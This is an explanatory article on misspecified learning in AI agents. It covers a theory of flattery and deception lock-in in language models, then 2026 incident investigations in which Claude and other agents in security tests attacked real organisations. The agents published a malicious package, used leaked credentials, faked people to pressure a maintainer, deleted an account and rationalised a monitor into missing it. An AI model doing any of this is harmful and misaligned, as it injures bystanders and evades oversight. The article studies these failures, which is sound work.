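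Some agents never settle on one action. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2 it sells 34 units on average, for revenue of 68, and at 10 it sells 2 units, for revenue of 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5, but no such line passes through both points. While it charges 2, its best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price, which predicts revenue of 100 at the higher price, so it raises the price. While it charges 10, every line that fits its data predicts revenue of more than 53 at the lower price, so it cuts the price. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which it charges 10 one time in 36. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, interpret this as the long-run frequency of a monopolist that keeps alternating between the prices and never deliberately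 randomises.

### Flattery that pays less than honesty

Xu and colleagues apply this theory to an assistant talking to a user who has made a mistake. The assistant can flatter the user by agreeing or be honest and correct the mistake, and each answer either earns a reward or doesn't. Describing this situation takes two numbers, the reward rates for flattery and for honesty, but the assistant's model has only one, θ. It assumes that flattery earns a reward with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the more often it expects one to be rewarded, the less often it expects the other to be.

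A rewarded flattering answer and an unrewarded honest answer both count as evidence that users want agreement. The best-fitting θ is the share of all answers that count this way. If the assistant flatters a share π of the time, and the true reward rates are p_S for flattery and p_H for honesty, then

θ = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

The assistant flatters if θ is above 0.5 and is honest if it is below.

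Suppose flattery is actually rewarded 60% of the time and honesty 80%. An assistant that always flatters estimates θ at 0.6. It therefore expects honesty to be rewarded only 40% of the time and never switches. An assistant that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. If π is the share of answers that flatter, the tipping point is where 0.6π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5, which gives π = 0.75. An assistant that has flattered more than 75% of the time will keep flattering, even though about 20% of its answers may have been honest and rewarded more often.

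Luck in the first few answers can decide which of the two outcomes occurs. If the assistant starts with no preference and tosses a coin whenever the evidence is exactly balanced, the formula implies about a 23% chance that it ends up flattering for ever. If it flatters whenever the evidence is balanced, the chance is 40%. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, proved more generally that suitable starting beliefs can make an equilibrium almost certain if the agent clearly prefers what it is doing there.

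Rewarding honesty more often does not make an assistant that always flatters stop flattering. Even if honesty were rewarded every time, the assistant would never learn this because it gives no honest answers, and the tipping point would only rise to 83%. Lowering the reward rate for flattery below 50% does make it stop. According to the theory, honesty is the only lasting outcome when flattery is rewarded less than half the time and honesty more than half. An agent that knew both rates would choose honesty whenever it was rewarded more often than flattery.

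If both rates are below 50%, the assistant behaves like the monopolist. Suppose flattery is rewarded 30% of the time and honesty 40%. After a long run of flattery, θ is 0.3 and the assistant expects honesty to be rewarded 70% of the time, so it switches. After a long run of honesty, θ is 0.6 and flattery looks better, so it switches back. Xu and colleagues say this case has no equilibrium, meaning that neither action can last by itself. The mixed equilibrium from Esponda and Pouzo's theory still exists, with flattery chosen one time in three.

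They reuse the same equations for hallucination, where a language model confidently invents facts. In this version, fluent falsehoods replace flattery and truthful answers replace honesty.

### Deception that failure does not discourage

In their model of deception, the agent knows exactly what each outcome is worth but may be unable to imagine the real risk. An honest action always earns 10 points. A deceptive one earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone detects it. If the risk of detection is p, deception is worth

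100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

This equals 10 when p is 0.45, so honesty is better whenever the risk is above 45%.

Suppose an agent cannot represent a detection risk above 10%, but the real risk is 90%. Each detection raises its estimate until it reaches 10%. The agent then expects deception to earn 80 points on average, when it really earns −80. It keeps deceiving because honesty earns only 10.

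An agent whose model allows any risk between 10% and 60% would raise its estimate to 60%, expect −20 from deception and become honest. Honest behaviour gives it no further information about the risk, so nothing it sees would contradict a return to a lower estimate. Xu and colleagues call this brittle alignment. An agent whose model allows only risks of 90% or more never tries deception, even if the real risk is zero.

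The second agent's model class is also misspecified, because the highest risk it can consider is 60% and the true risk is 90%, but it still learns enough to stop. The pessimistic agent's model class is correct if the real risk is 95% and misspecified if it is zero, and the agent is honest in both cases. An agent's behaviour depends on whether its possible beliefs lie above or below 45%.

### What six language models did

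Xu and colleagues ran both games on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They did not retrain the models, so the models could learn only from the last ten actions and their rewards, which each prompt included.

In the flattery game, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. The prompt told it to maximise a user satisfaction score and to check the record for what was really earning rewards. The researchers tested a 10 by 10 grid of reward rates, with ten runs of 50 steps for each combination, and measured behaviour in the last ten steps.

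The table compares their results with the theory's predictions. The last column gives figures for a much simpler rule, which repeats an action after a reward and otherwise switches. These figures assume that "low" means 20% and "high" means 80%.

| Reward for flattery | Reward for honesty | Theory | Language models | Repeat-or-switch rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Always honest | Almost no flattery | Flatters 20% of the time, switches on 32% of steps |
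| High | Low | Always flatters | Almost always flattered | Flatters 80%, switches on 32% |
| High | High | Either one, depending on the start | Flattery rates varied widely | Flatters 50%, switches on 20% |
| Low | Low | Alternates | Most frequent switching | Flatters 50%, switches on 80% |

In the deception game, the language models chose between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it, with payoffs of 100, −100 and 10. The researchers set the real risk of detection at 11 levels from 0 to 100% and used three system prompts, one for each range of beliefs. Each condition again had ten runs of 50 steps, and the researchers measured deception in the last 20 steps.

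The results again followed the theory. With the overconfident prompt, the language models chose the exploit nearly every time, even when detection was certain. With the pessimistic prompt, they almost never did, even when there was no risk. With the intermediate prompt, deception became less common as the real risk rose, but often continued at risks above 45%.

### Other explanations for the results

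The theory assumes that the assistant uses one number for two reward rates, and Xu and colleagues argue that language models have this flaw after training. The flattery experiment does not test for it directly, and agents without the flaw could produce all four patterns.

Suppose an agent estimates the success rates of two actions separately, assumes 50% for any action it has no record of, and remembers only its last ten outcomes. If both actions succeed 80% of the time, its estimate for the one it tries first soon rises above 50%, and it usually never tries the other. If both succeed 20% of the time, its estimate for the current action falls below 50% and it switches to the other. Once the first action's failures drop out of its memory, the estimate for that action returns to 50% and the agent switches back. When only one action succeeds often, the agent usually finds it and stays with it.

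An agent of this kind can stay stuck on flattery even when the truth is among its candidate models, because it never takes the action that would reveal it. In their 2026 review, Esponda and Pouzo distinguish this situation as a self-confirming equilibrium. Xu and colleagues compare their flawed assistant with one that already knows both reward rates, which corrects the model class and supplies the missing data at once. The comparison therefore overstates how much of the lock-in comes from misspecification. If the assistant gained only a second number, it would still expect 60% from flattery and perhaps 50% from honesty, and would keep flattering until it tried something else.

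*When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes language models as short-sighted in games that involve repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, because they stick to known rewards and explore too little. The paper also reports that training on such games improved their performance, which suggests that ordinary training may remedy lock-in without a redesign of the models' beliefs.

The wide spread of flattery rates when both rewards were high is also weak evidence. The spread covers all the combinations in that quarter of the grid, and flattery is rewarded more than honesty in nearly half of them. An agent that knew both reward rates would flatter in those and be honest in most of the others, so its flattery rates would also vary widely.

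The alternation is better evidence for the theory, since an agent that remembered everything and estimated the two rates separately would eventually stop switching. But *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) did not find alternation when language models chose repeatedly between two options that each gave a reward about 25% of the time. Both the one-number theory and the repeat-or-switch rule predict frequent switching here. At the less random settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of their losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. They almost always started with the option labelled X, and a few early wins were enough to keep them there. The options had neutral labels, so the models had no reason to think of them as opposites. Xu and colleagues' prompt also told their models to look for what was earning rewards, which may have made those models readier to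 switch.

To separate the explanations, researchers could instead show a language model a record of 80 flattering answers, 48 of them rewarded, and 20 honest answers, 16 of them rewarded. An agent with one number counts 52 of the 100 answers in favour of agreement (the 48 rewarded flattering ones and the 4 unrewarded honest ones) and goes on flattering. An agent with two numbers compares a 60% reward rate for flattery with 80% for honesty and becomes honest. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the record came from each language model's own choices, so a model that had settled on flattery had little or no evidence about honesty.

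The deception experiment has a more basic problem, because the beliefs came from the prompts. The overconfident prompt told the language model to act as a hacker who puts the risk below 10%, and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures." A language model that followed this instruction would keep choosing the exploit whatever happened. The pessimistic prompt said that safety was the highest priority, which changes the goal as well as the belief. These results show that language models can follow an instruction to ignore evidence for 50 steps, but not that any language model's beliefs are limited in this way without such an instruction.

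The intermediate prompt told the language models to estimate the risk from how often they had been caught, and to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. After ten honest choices in a row, the record no longer contained any attempts at deception, so the models had nothing to estimate from and could well have tried again. This may be why some deception persisted when the risk was high. If so, the short record caused it, rather than the brittleness the theory describes.

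As a test of correction, the deception experiment changes the stated beliefs but not the payoffs, and the behaviour changes as expected. That would be strong evidence if the prompts had changed nothing else. No independent replication or published critique of either experiment seems to have appeared yet.

### Designing an agent's beliefs

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what an agent is able to believe as well as what it is rewarded for, an approach they call subjective model engineering. An agent that cannot believe it would get away with deception would never find deception worthwhile, whatever the real risk. The researchers propose building such an agent by adding a separate risk-assessment module with a lower limit on the risk it reports, by including many more examples of failure and caution in the training data, or by finding the circuits in a neural network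 that represent the risk of detection and disabling the network's ability to represent a low risk.

They also propose calling a system safe if none of its "rationalizable" actions is unsafe. An action is rationalizable if the system could keep returning to it, even as part of a cycle, on the basis of beliefs that its own behaviour allows it to hold. This standard is stricter than checking a plan against the system's world model, because a plan can pass that check when the world model is wrong. But applying the definition requires a list of what the system can believe, which nobody can write for a language model.

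The pessimistic agent is misspecified on purpose, and its honesty depends on the stakes. With a floor of 90% on its estimate of the risk, it refuses a deception worth 100 points. If success were worth 1,100 points, it would expect 0.1 × 1,100 − 0.9 × 100 = 20 points from deceiving, which is more than the 10 it gets for honesty, and the floor would have to rise to about 91%. Designers would need to know in advance the most that any deception could be worth to the agent, because it still values the gains from deception and is honest only because it expects to be caught.

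A belief that evidence cannot change also causes errors elsewhere. An agent that overestimates every risk would refuse harmless requests and could not learn from the results that it was being too careful. If developers can identify the unsafe action well enough to make the agent pessimistic about it, a direct rule against the action seems simpler and would not require the agent to believe something false.

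Lowering the reward for flattery is more practical, but Xu and colleagues consider it brittle because a new situation could push the reward back above 50%. Still, their theory is useful to developers because it shows that a training signal can favour honesty on average without changing a flattering system. This holds for any system that rarely tries honesty, whether or not it confuses honesty with disagreement.

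### Agents that test their own beliefs

The agents in Esponda and Pouzo's theory never suspect that their model is wrong. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that can replace its model. The agent acts on one model, compares it with some alternatives, and switches when the observed results are sufficiently more likely under one of them. Ba proved that a wrong model can persist against every possible alternative only if there is an equilibrium in which it exactly predicts the results of the agent's own actions.

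This separates the two traps. The assistant that always flatters predicts a reward 60% of the time and gets one that often, so no rival model can explain its data better and it has no reason to switch. The overconfident deceiver predicts detection 10% of the time and is detected 90% of the time. Under its model, the probability of nine or more detections in ten attempts is about 1 in 110 million, and almost any rival would fit the results better. An agent that compared its predictions with its results would escape from the deception trap within a few attempts, but would have to try honesty to escape from the flattery trap.

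Competition between agents does not necessarily remove wrong models either. *Which Misspecifications Persist* considers a population in which models spread when they lead to better results. A model that fits the data better can still disappear if it leads its users to choose an action with worse results.

Recent work on AI agents has begun to build in this kind of checking. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its beliefs about its surroundings as written rules, each giving the expected result of an action under certain conditions. In one example, an agent has to make a chemical that it believes is stable up to 120 °C but that breaks down at 100 °C. Telling the agent to use a lower temperature would fix that one task, while a tested rule about when the chemical breaks down would also help it store and ship the product.

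The agent proposes a new rule when a result contradicts its prediction, or when it does not know something that would change its next decision. It decides what would count against the rule before testing it on later events or in an experiment. A rule can guide decisions only after support from separate episodes, different objects and independent tests. Counterexamples narrow, suspend or remove the rule, but the underlying language model does not change.

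Wang and colleagues compared this agent with an otherwise identical one that could not use any learned rules. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed rose from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. This is close to a correction test, because the goal and the language model stayed the same and only the beliefs about the environment could improve. The remaining failures must have had other causes or involved beliefs the agent did not correct. The agent's lead over a rival system that also updates its world model was smaller, about 10 and 4 percentage points when both could consult a memory of past events. In a simulated laboratory where it had to discover numerical laws by experiment, the agent completed 83% of the normal tasks and 58% of the harder ones, while every other method they tested completed none.

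Such an agent would quickly notice the mismatch in the deception trap. In the flattery trap, it would have to recognise that it had never tested honesty. The requirement for direct evidence helps here, because the assumption that honesty earns whatever reward flattery doesn't could not become an approved rule without some honest answers to support it. But the agent experiments only if it sees that the result could change its decision, and it may not see this if its underlying language model strongly predicts that honesty earns little reward.

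Checking untried situations is easier when the true rules are known. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) is about neural networks that solve economic models. The usual method checks the equations only in situations that the network's own solution leads to, so the solution can look accurate but be wrong about a rare disaster. When Schaab and Scheidegger also checked the equations in situations the solution seldom or never reached, errors in the disaster region fell by a factor of about ten. An AI assistant has no exact equations for what users want, and it can find out only by giving answers that might get less reward.

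It is not clear how often working agents get stuck in the way the theory describes. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, reconstructed what language-model agents believed about the state of their task at each step and compared it with the true state. In household tasks, the agents' wrong beliefs were shallow, and they often recovered from them. These beliefs concerned things like an object's location, which the next observation could contradict. In other tasks, the agents kept taking valid individual steps after their overall picture of the task had become wrong, so checking each step would not have revealed the error.

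## AI agents that treated the real internet as a simulation

In 2026 several AI agents misjudged whether the computers and people they were dealing with were real. On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that three of them had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and withdrew its first explanation in a long analysis.

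All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The same outside partner built every exercise. The instructions said the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems were in scope. Anthropic had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks, as is usual in such tests. In each run, one agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

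Mythos 5 recognised that its assigned target was fictional. It soon found a way onto the real internet but kept describing what it found there as part of a simulation. It tried to get money and a phone number to register accounts, and eventually published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation, but one leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

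An unreleased research model lost access to its target, a practice machine, when the machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and tested whether the internet was real. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one, which belonged to an unrelated organisation. When the model recognised a real company's name, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

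Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its fictional target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the worst run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise, and read one person's personal information.

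After finding this case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as severe.

### A false belief, or a biased one

Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures. The agents had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes out as it works), and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. On that account, the testers had given the agents a false belief, much as Xu and colleagues' prompts had done on purpose in the deception game.

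By September, Anthropic thought that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. It now blamed the agents' behaviour on biased reasoning, in which an agent interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and on recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

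The case for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each output from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the rest.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and an agent that has read it should need stronger evidence that the internet is real. Suppose the instruction justifies odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is three times as likely on the real internet. Seven independent outputs would then make the real internet more likely, since 3⁷ is 2,187. Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions, so an honest reasoner with a strong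 prior would have had plenty of time to change its mind.

Mythos 5 could keep believing it was in a simulation by assuming that the simulation copied everything. A perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet, so no output would be evidence against the simulation. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 described them as scripted actors in the exercise. But such a replica is very unlikely to begin with, because someone would have had to copy payment processors, email providers and security firms for a single test. Each additional service that Mythos 5 had to assume was copied should have made it less confident that it was in a simulation.

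Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as the evidence that they might grew stronger. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked it about this possibility. About 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, but only about 15% did by action 250, and almost none did when it published the package, around action 1,400. The figure later jumped to about 40%, after the software running the agent condensed its record into a summary for the second time, as such software does when a record grows too long for the language model to hold.

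Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read (27% of the time, against 13% otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

Anthropic ran something close to the correction test to find out whether the stated belief caused the behaviour. It restarted the agent from chosen points in the run, changed what the agent had just seen, and recorded what the agent did next.

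One of these points came just before Mythos 5 decided to publish the package. In replays of the original record, it wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time. After Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as a genuine security certificate, the share rose to 88%. Mythos 5 went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. In one replay it wrote that this "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

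This result is weaker than it looks, because a model can say that a target might be real without believing it. When Anthropic asked after the replays whether the agent's actions might affect real people or systems, 17% of answers were yes or maybe with the added evidence and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The added evidence may have changed what Mythos 5 mentioned more than what it believed.

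An agent that tolerates a lot of risk could also behave the same way after a small change in belief. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. If winning the exercise is worth the same whether or not the target is real, an agent that proceeds at 5% is treating harm to a stranger as less than 20 times as bad as losing the exercise. A more accurate probability estimate would not change how the agent weighs that harm.

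When Anthropic added one line to an output saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. So its belief about the world affected its actions, but only once the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the decision, compared with 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model.

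Anthropic looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5 with tools that translate a language model's internal activity into words. The model called its surroundings simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these the tools produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. These tools can invent descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Two agents with different mistakes

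The research model at least tried to find out whether its environment was real. It reasoned about this for roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and found evidence on both sides. The security certificates it checked were genuine, but a well-known public store of files was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real environment, while the agent itself had judged that 31% did. The agent concluded that it was in a simulation, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of this stretch, so the original result was not a fluke.

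The agent's decision to stop probably depended heavily on whether it believed the situation was real, but recognising a real company's name was seldom enough to convince it. When Anthropic replayed the moment of recognition, the agent backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one. When Anthropic began the agent's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it backed off every time. When the statement was instead that the internet was simulated, it never did.

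In later questioning, the research model was told that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its conclusion about whether the internet was real. The question was leading, so these concessions are weak evidence of what the agent had been doing. Mythos 5 made such concessions much less often.

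Opus 4.7 never thought it was in a simulation. When asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time, usually reasoning that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the permission did not cover this.

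Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour in response to evidence about permission, but not evidence that the company was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays and in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted. Nearly all of the remaining activity was reading pages. A firmer note in the user's message reduced the rate to zero.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
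|---|---|---|---|
| What it said about its surroundings | Simulated internet | Sealed replica of the internet | Real company taking part in the exercise |
| Evidence judged real when copies saw it alone | 79% | 66% | Not tested |
| Evidence judged real during the run | 1% | 31% | Not tested |
| Change that had little or no effect | Signs that the system was real | Recognising a real company's name (5.5% backed off) | Signs that the company was real |
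| Change that stopped the original attack | A plain statement that the host was real | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | A note that access was prohibited |

Even so, Opus 4.7 was reckless by its own estimates. When Anthropic asked it to assign probabilities to three explanations, it gave, on average, 47% to an arrangement with a real company, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. In replays, its reasoning mentioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

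Anthropic has not run similar replays for the early version of Opus 4.6. None of that agent's reasoning described a simulation, and 87% of it treated the machines as part of the exercise, so its mistake looks more like Opus 4.7's.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise by seven language models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

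In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, and nobody had misinformed them about being connected. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think the exercise had no legitimate solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the exercise.

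Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at various companies and at the institute had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests. The NTSB made a similar argument about the Tempe crash, that the danger of unfinished software depends on the safeguards around it. Better monitoring would probably have cut these runs short, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents behaved as they did.

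In this incident, Mythos 5 was mistaken more about the people involved than about the machines. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned at one point that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website that hosts the project, but kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. When the software condensed the record of Mythos 5's work, the summary called the developers "personas", so the mistake carried over into the next stretch of work.

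UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) announced replay results in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gave the details. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns, with another language model simulating replies from the outside world.

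After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked as often as before. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Correcting the facts changed the agent's answers but not its actions, while the explicit order stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, the correction would have changed its actions too.

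Other language models showed a similar gap. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in replays where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and slight or absent in the others. Opus 5.5 never attacked.

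Anthropic replayed the same run for its October assessment. From one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other language models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Anthropic said the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents" (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

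### Why the replays gave different answers

One plain sentence stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's September replays, but 16 additions did not stop it in the institute's replays. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

Anthropic's sentence appeared in the latest output, just before the decision. The institute's additions were in a long summary of earlier work, which also recorded an attack already well under way. The scope reminder lost its effect quickly, so position alone might explain much of the difference. Mythos 5 also noticed that some statements in the edited summary contradicted one another, which let it choose among them.

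Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 before it had committed to its plan, while the institute restarted it when it was about to submit the code. They measured different things too. Anthropic's figure of zero refers to the original route over a few turns and leaves out replays in which the model looked for a simulated alternative. The institute allowed 50 turns and counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

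A more awkward problem with all these replays is that they really were simulations. An agent that says it is in a simulation is right, and its willingness to attack there may not carry over to real targets. The institute left the language model GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis for this reason. In a broader test with 100 invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, while Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%.

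In that broader test, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models also suspected that someone was testing their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. So Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising a test.

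Anthropic attributes more of the behaviour to training, a disagreement that XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also notes. Anthropic's September analysis gives some direct evidence for this. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and it earned a reward only by accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it, which the company now considers a mistake.

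It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and about 5.2 for the starting point. Awareness of being tested could affect these scores too, but the copy and the released model were at least trained from the same partly trained model.

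Newer models also did better in Anthropic's own invented capture-the-flag scenarios, though they improved less than in the institute's. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These percentages are not comparable with the institute's, because Anthropic's measure included acts such as faking an identity and its automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour.

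So far, the analysis comes from the company that built Mythos 5 and the institute that ran one of the tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases, with access to staff and confidential records. The institute is also sharing its records with METR. METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents yet. In the meantime, Anthropic's September account deserves some trust because it is less flattering to the company than the account it replaced.

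### Motivated reasoning as a rival explanation

A wrong model of the world explains the incidents only if the agents' belief that the internet was simulated came first and led to the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues favour another explanation for Mythos 5, which they call motivated reasoning: the agent was already committed to its approach and reasoned its way to whatever conclusion would make that approach acceptable.

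They collected 15 bad arguments that language models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Most often, the models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was staged, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another argument was that responsible organisers would never send anyone to attack a stranger, which assumes that the organisers had planned the attack. Mythos 5 also cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although that was the correct year. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison.

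The one-sidedness of Mythos 5's arguments doesn't rule out an innocent mistake. The maintainer was real, so any argument that the maintainer was simulated had to be a bad one, and an agent that sincerely held this false belief would also have argued only for it. It is harder to explain as an innocent mistake why Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued the attack, without any new evidence. A lack of general ability doesn't explain the pattern, because less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments.

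A simpler possibility is that the belief often played no part. Depending on the language model, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked. In the others, the agent never raised the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions and poorly to long, difficult tasks. An agent trained this way could know the right answer and not use it, like the default assistant in Naveed and Fain's study, which abandoned answers that it could defend.

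It is unclear why Mythos 5 so readily concluded that it was in a simulation. Language models do much of their training in simulated environments, where that conclusion is usually correct. Anthropic suspects that this biases them towards the same conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card, on the grounds that the situation was simulated. The rate fell during training, so the training does not seem to have rewarded the habit consistently. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the agent finish its task, but they had no access to the training data.

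Excuses of this kind also defeat some safeguards. Anthropic ran the records through a monitor that uses another Claude model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that nothing was real. When that reasoning was hidden, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block agents in real time when they try to leave their test environment, did catch the behaviour.

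### Which of these were errors in a model

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a wrong model causing harm. It thought it had permission, and it mostly stopped when it learned otherwise. This evidence is imperfect, because a notice forbidding access both informs the agent and orders it to stay out, so an obedient agent might stop regardless of what it had believed. Opus 4.7 also failed to check, which was a separate fault.

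The research model's belief also mattered, since inserting into its reasoning the claim that the internet was real, or that it was simulated, completely switched its behaviour. But the goal of finishing the task seems to have shaped that belief. When Anthropic replayed the model's deliberations with only unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets and always began looking for others that might be simulated.

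The false belief explains Mythos 5's misbehaviour better in one incident than in the other. In Anthropic's incident, the agent dropped its original plan after a plain correction, so the false belief was part of the cause, even if the agent had dismissed weaker evidence against it. In the institute's incident, the agent attacked even though it could state the truth, so the belief was at most an excuse, and correcting it did not stop the misbehaviour.

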